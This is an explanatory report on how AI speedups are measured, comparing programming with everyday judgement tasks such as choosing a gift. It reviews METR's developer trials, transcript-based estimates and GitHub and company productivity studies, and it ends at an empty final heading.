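# How much AI speeds up programming compared with everyday choices such as picking a gift

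## What a speedup is, and why compare programming with choosing a gift

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as chatbots save people time on many tasks, but the amount varies. Programming is one of the tasks that researchers have timed most often. Programmers can check a program by running tests on it, and they have coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Choosing a birthday present is very different because no test can show whether a present is good. That depends on the recipient's tastes and on what the giver's effort means to them. Most people do both kinds of task each week, so an estimate of how much AI speeds people up in general has to account for both.

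### The speedup factor

A task's speedup factor is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor of 2 means the work is twice as fast with AI, 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 means AI made the work slower.

Studies often report a percentage instead, and the percentages do not all mean the same thing. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by the research organisation METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) estimated the percentage change in time, which is time with AI divided by time without it, minus one. A positive number means the work took longer with AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to rates, and that using it for a change in time is a mild abuse of language. This usage can mislead readers, as when METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" in a follow-up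 trial, which looks like a slowdown but means 18% less time.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures speedup as the share of time saved, which is one minus the ratio of time with AI to time without. In its summary, "80% less time" becomes Claude speeding up tasks "by about 80%". A reader could easily take that to mean 80% more work per hour, a factor of 1.8, but 80% less time is a factor of 5. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, use efficiency instead, which AI multiplies by one plus some gain. If output stays the same, that multiplier is the speedup factor.

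| Wording | Conversion | Speedup factor | A 60-minute task now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "19% longer" | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.19) | 0.84 | 71 minutes |
| "speedup of -18%" | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.18) | 1.22 | 49 minutes |
| "76% more efficient" | 1 + 0.76 | 1.76 | 34 minutes (43% less) |
| "80% less time" | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.80) | 5 | 12 minutes |

The third row only shows how to read the phrase. Blank and colleagues applied a further scaling in their model to get the percentages they print, so 1.76 is not their estimate of a speedup.

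Percentages of time saved also make large speedups look more alike than factors do. Going from 10% to 20% less time raises the factor from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it from 5 to 10. Converting between percentages and factors is exact for a single task but can give the wrong result for averages. Suppose two one-hour tasks take 18 minutes and 6 minutes with AI. The average saving is 80% (from 70% and 90%), which converts to a factor of 5, but the average of the two factors, 3.3 and 10, is 6.7. The correct factor for the pair is 5, because total time falls from 120 minutes to 24.

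### Speed, quality and value

A speedup factor compares how long the same piece of work takes with and without AI, but the work is often not quite the same. Some developers in METR's follow-up trial said that the quality of their code, the amount of documentation they wrote, or the number of tests they wrote differed depending on whether they had AI. If the version made with AI lacks the documentation, part of the time saved comes from leaving that work undone. A speedup factor can also understate the benefit of AI. A shopper who uses it to look at forty possible presents in ten minutes, when an hour in the shops would have turned up five, may benefit from the wider choice as well as the time saved.

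A large speedup on one task can add little to the total value of what a person does. In a survey of technical workers, METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, so the speedup is large, but the dashboard does not matter much to the project. Likewise, someone who can choose presents in a fraction of the old time might start buying them for colleagues who never expected any, which would hardly improve the giver's week. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, which can all differ for the same person.

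### The steps inside each task

METR also points out that there is no standard way to divide a person's time into tasks. The same is true of dividing a task into steps, but a rough division is still useful because AI helps with some steps much more than with others.

One bug in the trial by Becker and colleagues was in a function that splits text into sentences. Given the phrase "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. To fix this, a developer first has to understand the fault by reading the function, finding where it ends a sentence too early, and deciding what the correct output would be. The developer then writes the change and tests it by running the function again on the birthday phrase and similar ones, usually adding those cases to the project's automatic tests. Finally, a second developer typically reviews the proposed change (a "pull request")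 before it becomes part of the program.

AI can do nearly all of the writing and testing. It can also do much of the understanding, since it can read the code. But it can't read what the project's developers know and never wrote down, for instance that another program relies on the old behaviour. In review, AI can look for mistakes, but someone responsible for the project still has to decide whether the change belongs in it.

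Using AI also adds steps. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of developers at work, and their labels included prompting an AI system, waiting for it and reviewing its output, as well as reading, writing and testing. All of these count towards the time a task takes with AI.

Someone choosing a present first recalls what the person likes, perhaps from a remark in the spring about a broken teapot. The giver then finds ideas, compares them, judges which would suit the person, and buys one. A chatbot can obviously help with finding ideas and comparing prices and features. University of Cincinnati's *Can ChatGPT help holiday shoppers?* (2025) mentions both brainstorming and keeping to a budget. AI companies have been trying to help with buying too. Fortune (2025) described their efforts to let users pay inside their apps, with the search company Perplexity adding PayPal as a way to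 check out.

An AI can't easily do the recalling for the giver. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) lists what a chatbot needs to know before it can suggest a gift: the recipient's interests, age range and preferred type of gift, and the giver's budget. The giver has to supply this information unless the assistant already has access to years of messages between the two people, and no database will contain the remark about the teapot.

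Judging whether a gift fits needs the same private knowledge, and the giver may not have enough of it either. Mohseni, Sajedi and Hussain note in *Gift recommendation systems* that givers often struggle to predict how the recipient will react, so a second opinion from AI might help. But a gift has to do more than match the recipient's tastes. *Gift giving in the age of AI* also treats it as a signal about the relationship, and it is not obvious that a giver can leave that part to AI and still send the signal.

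Speeding up one step can also change how long the others take. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) describes a programmer who spends half the time coding and half debugging, and who debugs faster in code they wrote themselves. Suppose AI takes over all four hours of coding in an eight-hour day. If debugging still takes four hours, the overall speedup is a factor of 2. If debugging the unfamiliar code takes six hours, the speedup drops to 1.33. Something similar could happen with gifts if browsing the shops is also how the giver remembers what the person likes.

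### Verifiable tasks and judgement tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked objectively and with little effort. A judgement task has no agreed test, so whether the result is good depends on someone's preferences. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five things that make checking easy: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. A bug fix with thorough tests does well on nearly all of these. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that producing code is hard, but one can then compile and run it.

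A gift doesn't meet the first condition, since two close friends of the recipient may disagree about what would be a good one. It also does badly on the other conditions. The one recipient gives a single verdict, possibly weeks later, and politeness makes it unreliable.

The line between the two kinds of task is blurred. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and checking another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own. Some parts of choosing a present are easy to check, such as the price, the size and the delivery date. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single natural kind, and the distinction that matters here is between tasks that are slow to check and tasks that have no agreed test. Whether a new diet improves health is a factual question, though answering it would take years. Even years of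 study would not produce an agreed test of a good present, so of the two, only choosing the present is a judgement task in the sense used here.

In this report, choosing a gift represents a class of everyday judgement tasks, such as picking a film for a family evening, deciding what to cook for guests and planning a holiday. Picking a film is quite similar to choosing a gift, as the 2024 chatbot paper lists similar things to consider for it: genre, period, running time and who will be watching. Some household tasks are different. Blank and colleagues mention troubleshooting household appliances among the things people look up online, and the test there is whether the appliance works again.

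### Ways to measure a speedup

A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance. Becker and colleagues had developers list real jobs from their own projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI for each job, and the developers recorded their time. The jobs had to be fixed before the flip because people with AI might otherwise split their work into smaller pieces or write longer code for the same purpose, and so appear to do more. One could test gift choices the same way, with a coin flip for each name on a Christmas list. The characteristic error in such trials is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks measured are not typical. According to METR, developers increasingly refuse to work without AI, or hold back the tasks on which they expect it to help most, so the biggest gains are left out and the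 estimate is probably too low. Assigning AI by developer instead of by task reduces the bias from withheld tasks, but makes it even harder to recruit developers who are keen on AI. It is also hard to measure time spent on a task when a developer works on something else while an agent runs.

Before-and-after usage data cover far more people, and nobody has to give up AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows programmers on GitHub, a site where they store and share code. It uses a matched event study, which compares people who adopt an AI tool with similar people around the date of adoption. Blank and colleagues do something comparable with the web browsing of American households before and after ChatGPT appeared. But such records show activity rather than finished results, and a programmer can save more changes without completing more software. The household data show how much time people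 spent but not what they accomplished, so Blank and colleagues use a model to predict how much time households would have spent on productive tasks online if AI had not made them more efficient. They interpret a shortfall from that prediction as greater efficiency, so their answer depends on the model's assumptions about how people divide their time. People who take up AI may also differ from those who do not, and researchers have to correct for this statistically.

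Self-report is the cheapest method, and the only practical one for some questions. METR's survey asked respondents, among other things, how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. Answers tend to be too high. Respondents have to imagine a month they never lived through. METR also suspects that people asked about value often answer about speed, and that those who finish a long survey on AI may have unusual views of it. It is hard to know how much to reduce the estimates, because hardly anyone has surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

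In the newest method, an AI model reads a record of the work and estimates how long it would have taken without AI. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate both how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. METR (2026) tried this on its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed something as time with AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models read finished pull requests and took the middle estimate of the unassisted hours. The resulting speedup factors are likely to be too high. People bring AI the tasks it is good at, and without it they would have built less or built something simpler, so the hours "saved" include hours that nobody would have spent. In METR's checks, the AI judge also mostly guessed longer times than people did, and METR treats its figures as a soft upper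 bound. Anthropic acknowledges that chat records also leave out whatever the person does after closing the window, including checking the answer. This may include an hour of testing for a programmer, or several days of wondering whether a present is right for someone choosing one.

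## Timing programmers with and without AI

The first widely quoted figure came from GitHub, whose researchers asked 95 developers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub's AI assistant Copilot needed 55.8% less time than those without it, a speedup factor of about 2.3. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, found no productivity number repeated more often, though it comes from a single two-hour exercise. The exercise also favoured AI. Becker and colleagues point out that the developers could see the tests their program had to pass, and that AI models had probably been trained on many similar programs.

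### How METR ran its 2025 trial

To time programmers on their real work, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 jobs they chose themselves, mostly bug fixes and new features. Where they could, they split jobs longer than about two hours into smaller ones.

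For each job, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. Developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and screen recordings suggest that they used no AI in about 16% of those jobs. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

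After finishing a job, the developer submitted it for review, made any corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time, including corrections. If the time spent on corrections weren't counted, a developer could look fast by submitting careless work.

The forecasts also helped with the analysis. Chance can hand one group harder jobs, and here it did: by the developers' own forecasts, the AI-allowed jobs would have averaged 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression of roughly this form:

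ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast) + error

"AI" is 1 if the coin flip meant the developer could use AI and 0 if it did not, and "forecast" is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1. By this measure, tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup factor of 0.84.

A simple comparison of average times gives 34% longer. Only part of the gap comes from the harder jobs. The rest comes from the logarithms, which make the regression measure the change on a typical job instead of the change in total hours. Suppose AI halves the time on one one-hour job and doubles it on another. On the typical job nothing has changed, because the two ratios cancel out, but the total has risen from 120 minutes to 150. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reran METR's published data both ways:

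| Change in time with AI | Before correcting for difficulty | After correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical job | 23% longer | 19% longer |
| Total hours | 34% longer | 24% longer |

In these data, the total rises more because the times varied more with AI. An employer paying by the hour would care about the bottom row.

The 95% confidence interval for the 19% increase in time runs from 2% to 39%. With only 16 developers, the lower end depends on the statistical method. When Lijo applied a correction for small samples, the interval ran from 0.2% shorter to 42% longer, so it just included no effect. Lijo also calculates that a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a time difference of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would require about 1,350 jobs. The trial is fairly strong evidence that AI did not make these developers much faster, but weaker evidence that it made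 them slower.

The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Programmers did each job only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated from the two sets of times that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the jobs or as many as 82%. The high figure is possible if AI made most jobs slightly quicker and a few much slower.

### What the developers believed

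Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes two hours without AI, this is like expecting to need 91 minutes and later believing it took 96, while the measured result implies about 143. Forecasts from outside experts were no more accurate. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists, who predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning researchers, who predicted 38%.

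The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they knew roughly which jobs would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

The screen recordings help explain that error. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They also spent somewhat more of it idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes a habit of opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, but reports doing this much less during the trial.

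Other research on AI coding assistants shows the same gap. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of these tools and found that results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. A programmer's own estimate of a speedup is weak evidence, even when it is made right after the work.

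### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other nine.

One of the five was how well the developers knew their projects. They slowed down more on the kinds of job they had most experience with. The maintainer of a very specialised part of one project said, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". But a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when a programmer saves a change) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

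The size of the projects made this worse. Developers reported that AI did badly in large, complicated code, sometimes making odd changes in unrelated places that took time to find and undo. It also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. These problems made the tools unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand.

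AI use was optional, so developers who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it. Over-optimism, the fifth cause, helps explain why they kept using it.

Some of the most common objections to the trial involve possible causes of the slowdown that remain unsettled. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, although many readers blamed inexperience. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of the time. Developers who reported using AI normally slowed down about as much as those who said that being in a study led them to use it more than was sensible.

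Developers may also have done more on each job when they had AI, which would explain part of the slowdown. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but with so few jobs the difference could be chance, and longer code can do the same thing as shorter code. However, the developers who said their jobs had grown with AI slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

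Becker and colleagues thought cheating was an unlikely cause of their result. In 54 recordings of jobs meant to be done without AI, they found three cases of someone using it anyway. They also warn against relying on any single comparison between groups of jobs, because splitting 246 jobs leaves few in each group.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet several times and many developers have moved from asking for help inside an editor to giving whole jobs to a coding agent. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues thought their result was consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect may well last longer than the 19% slowdown, since it depends less on the particular model.

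### The follow-up and its missing data

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs across 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and younger. The coin flip was the same, but the pay had dropped to $50 an hour. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the two groups:

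| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The choice of average matters, as it did in the first trial. Lijo compares total hours instead of the time for a typical job and finds that the returning developers took 25% less time with AI.

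METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because some developers and jobs are missing from them. A developer who enters a job in the trial has an even chance of having to do it without AI. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding some jobs back because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant said they avoided entering jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

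This can change the estimate a lot. For example, a developer might have ten jobs that each take 120 minutes without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 108 minutes and the other two to 12 minutes.

1. With all ten jobs in the trial, the total falls from 20 hours to just under 15, a speedup factor of 1.35.
2. The developer can guess which two jobs AI makes trivial, and leaves them out. The remaining eight fall from 16 hours to 14.4, so the trial measures a factor of 1.11.
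3. A second developer also has ten two-hour jobs, works four times as fast with AI, and refuses to take part. The true factor for the two together is about 2, but the trial still measures 1.11.

The coin flip can't correct this, because it only applies to the jobs that developers enter. More data is lost after the flip, because some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of those jobs, which leaves nothing to compare with that developer's other work.

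METR thinks the missing developers and jobs are a minority, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. Part of the rise in refusals may be due to the lower pay rather than better AI, since someone willing to work without AI for $150 an hour might refuse to do so for $50.

Timings are also less accurate when developers work on a second task while an agent runs. If a developer finishes both tasks in an hour and reports the full hour for each, the data don't show the time saved by doing them at once. The first trial largely avoided this problem because few developers worked that way yet.

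METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from the follow-up that newer models bring "material acceleration", but that the trial method has become unreliable. It seems fair to say that newer models speed up the work, but METR calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It is also considering a return to set exercises, which would stop people from choosing the tasks but would bring back the artificial work that the 2025 trial was meant to avoid.

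### How much could the missing jobs matter?

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to look for signs of gains from AI that the experiment may have missed. The more those gains vary between tasks and people, the more the experiment could miss by leaving out the ones AI helps most.

TFD estimates that AI cut the time by 6% over the whole sample. On jobs where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, it cut the time by 12%, compared with 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem able to predict to some extent where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much. The savings varied more between developers. In the version of the model used for that comparison, the average estimated saving was 7% and the largest was 25%.

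TFD then made a rough allowance for what was missing. It assumes that half of the jobs and half of the developers are absent, that the absent jobs gain an extra seven percentage points (the difference between 12% and 5%), and that the absent developers all resemble the one who gained most:

- For the developers who took part, the average of 6% and 13% is about 10%.
- For those who stayed away, the average of 25% and 32% is about 29%.
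- The average of the two groups is close to 20% less time, a factor of about 1.25.

TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards large gains, including the one-hour cut-off, and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Even so, 20% could be too low, because the calculation assumes that each missing person resembles someone in the trial, and the people who refused may be unlike anyone in it. For example, a job that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without is a saving of 90%, far outside the range in TFD's data. The reanalysis shows that gains vary in the data that remain, which makes METR's explanation more plausible, but it cannot show how much is missing.

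### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead observe them working with it and estimate how long the work would have taken without it. In a separate study, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of its technical staff ran with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o, shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. Another model, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would have needed for the successful part of the work.

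The instructions told the second model to leave out anything that a person working alone would not have done or would not have kept:

- failed attempts and abandoned plans
- time spent setting up the agent
- bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed
- explanations of code the agent had just written

Dividing the estimated hours by the hours people actually spent gave speedup factors from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another.

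The person with a factor of 13 ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. People can get more done by working on several jobs in parallel, and a trial that times one job at a time will miss that gain. But seven people are too few to show that the extra agents caused the higher factor, and the additional jobs may have been less important.

METR checked the model's estimates against 34 made by people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the two sets were fairly closely correlated (0.83 on a logarithmic scale). That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1.5 from a factor of 13, but hardly enough to distinguish 3 from 5.

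Several things suggest the factors are too high. The model tended to count a job as successful if the user left without complaining, even if the user had given up. It assessed each transcript separately, so it could credit the same work twice if someone started again in a new session. It also based its estimates on a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly work in their specialities and would have been quicker. When several of them estimated their own speedups over a few days, every estimate was below the model's figure. People in the 2025 trial had overestimated their own speedups, which makes this stronger evidence that the factors are too high.

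The time recorded with AI is probably also too low, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing might not be counted.

The largest problem may be that people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. METR examined eight finished changes for one person, who would not have made three and a half of them by hand (one counted as half). Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose someone spends two hours with an agent on work that the model estimates would take ten hours without AI. The speedup factor is 5, which suggests a saving of eight hours. If the person would not have done 47% of that work without AI, they would have spent only 5.3 hours, so the real saving is 3.3 hours. The extra work has some value, but usually less per hour than the work people would have done anyway.

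*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use coding agents, found that many respondents said they used them for unfamiliar code, exploration and jobs they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. For engineers like these, there is often no "time without AI" to compare with.

Finally, the transcripts cover only the hours people spent with the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI speeds up by a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, which AI does not shorten. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is a factor of 2.5.

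### The speedup in late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study design with the coding agents of late 2026. The controlled studies that appeared in the second half of that year are smaller or address a different question.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot deliberately limited to general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent. Because both groups had AI, the study can't show whether either tool is faster than working by hand, or by how much. It also used an older model,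 GPT-4.1, and a set exercise.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work. Developers in industry did six timed jobs a day for two days. One group used an AI agent on the first day and the other on the second. With this crossover design, a fast developer counts on both sides of the comparison. But the study had too few developers to give a figure for programmers in general.

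Other evidence, not based on timing programmers, suggests much larger gains. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents alone have raised the output of Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about 2.5, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

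Programmers can produce eight times as much code without working eight times as fast, since some of the increase may just be wordier code. Kwa calculates that developers in METR's 2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, and those tasks took longer. Programmers may also spend more of the day on code now that it is easier to produce. The amount of code they write also doesn't measure how much ends up in released software.

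Programmers still lose time in some of the ways that Becker and colleagues saw in 2025. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked what had lost people time, 49% of the 67 substantive answers mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned the work of checking it. A few respondents said that prompting and reviewing can take more time than the agent saves.

Experienced programmers are very probably faster with current agents. The speedup factors of 1.04 and 1.22 in METR's follow-up are more likely to be too low than too high, and they were measured with tools that are now a year old. For tasks people choose to give an agent, a factor of 3 or more is plausible, though the best evidence is transcripts from seven people at one organisation. The factor across all of a programmer's work should be lower, and no trial has measured it with today's tools.

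## Following the code through to released software

METR's trials timed one developer on one job at a time. The times included any corrections the developer made after review, but not the reviewer's hours or the days the change spent in a queue. Users benefit from a bug fix only once they can install a version that includes it, and a developer who writes fixes twice as fast does not necessarily get twice as many to users. Researchers count the output at each stage of the work to see how much of the gain reaches users.

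Code on GitHub usually goes through the same stages. A programmer changes code in one or more files and saves a set of related changes as a "commit". When the commits complete a piece of work, the programmer opens a pull request, and someone reviews it and merges it into the project. Every so often, the project's maintainers package the code as a numbered release.

The stage at which output is measured also matters to employers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI would double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A company could meet that target without releasing more software.

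### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 paper by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents complete a whole task on their own and then submit a pull request.

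Demirer and colleagues first had to work out when each person started using AI. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. Claude Code reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, so they looked for the first time someone changed such a file in a public project. Autonomous agents are easier to identify because they open pull requests under their own name or label.

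They then compared each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool. For someone who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025, the match would be a developer who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They measured each person's weekly output relative to that person's own earlier average. If the adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 and the match goes from 4 to 5, the increases are 125% and 25%, and the estimated effect is the difference, 100 percentage points.

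The match has to be active on the day because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. It comes from a year earlier because, by 2025, many developers with no public trace of AI were probably using it in private. Commits jump in the first week as people experiment, so the main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
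|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, are the rounded sums in the last column. They don't describe any one group of people, because the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. "Projects" counts the different projects someone contributed to in a week, not projects completed. The 30% for releases leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves.

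The releases figure also comes from a small part of the sample. A percentage change needs a starting value above zero, so the estimate covers only the 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code adopters who had made a release in the weeks before adoption. It leaves out anyone whose first release came with AI's help. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

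### What the matching cannot rule out

People may adopt a tool because they are about to get busy, and matching them with someone who was busy on one day won't fully correct for that. Demirer and colleagues tested for this using two tools that have no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, made 14% more commits in the long run, which the economists treat as no effect. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, made 23% more, though Docker may itself make people more productive. Busy periods could therefore account for perhaps 20 points of the 109% rise in commits. This kind of error would matter more for the 20% rise in releases, although both tools had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

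GitHub doesn't record hours, either, so someone who enjoys working with an agent and spends more evenings on it will look more productive even if they get no more done per hour. Because the matches come from the year before, anything else that raised activity in 2025 but not in 2024 also counts as an effect of AI.

The percentages are averages over people, so those who did little before have a large effect on them. In the paper's example, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only about 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, so the gain in total code is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

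Field experiments that randomly assigned autocomplete found a gain of roughly 26%, somewhat below the 36% from matching but close enough to support the method.

### New apps and their users

A release has little value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and, for three of them, measured how much people used the apps in their first three months. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's store began to rise after a long decline, but releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

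Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of the three stores that report it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may only have time to discover so many, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads also don't capture the value of an app that someone builds for their own family. But these figures make it hard to argue that the missing output is in the app stores.

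### Completed work inside companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied whole companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover 300 million events such as commits and pull requests. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* (2026), the sample includes more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026.

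In earlier work with Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated a company's adoption from its first business licence for Copilot or Cursor. For the new study, they combined direct measures of AI use with activity on GitHub. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes at companies that adopted at different times. If one company adopts agents in June and another in December, the second company's change between those months shows how the first would probably have changed without agents. By March 2026, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few remained for comparison towards the end.

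After companies adopted agents, their lines of code rose by 30% on average, their commits by 20% and their pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work using "issues" and "epics", the entries for tasks and major features in planning software such as Jira. The rate at which companies completed them showed no statistically significant change. The entries did not become larger or more complex, so bigger tasks can't explain this result. A modest rise in the completion rate is still possible, but one as large as the rise in code would be surprising.

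Code review slowed down. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%. Most of the companies had some form of automatic review by March 2026, but AI wrote only about 23% of the review comments.

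### Comparing the two studies

Both studies find that AI increases the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. One finds that commits rise 109% with interactive agents, while the other finds a 20% rise with agents. They also differ on whether the extra code leads to any more finished software.

Much of the difference in commits is probably because the two studies count different people. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose to use a tool, many of whom program only occasionally. Chen and Stratton average over a company's whole output, which includes work by people who hardly use AI, and occasional programmers add little to that total.

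The measures of finished work also differ. A release can contain one small fix or a year's work, and maintainers who find packaging easier may publish more often. An epic is a feature that a company planned in advance, and the number completed may depend more on what managers and customers ask for than on how quickly anyone codes. On a small public project, one person can write, approve and release a change in an afternoon, while companies usually require a colleague's review. AI could plausibly lead to more releases in public projects without more completed features in companies. The gap is also narrower than it looks, because releases did not clearly rise with two of the three interactive tools that had separate estimates.

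### Where the gain goes

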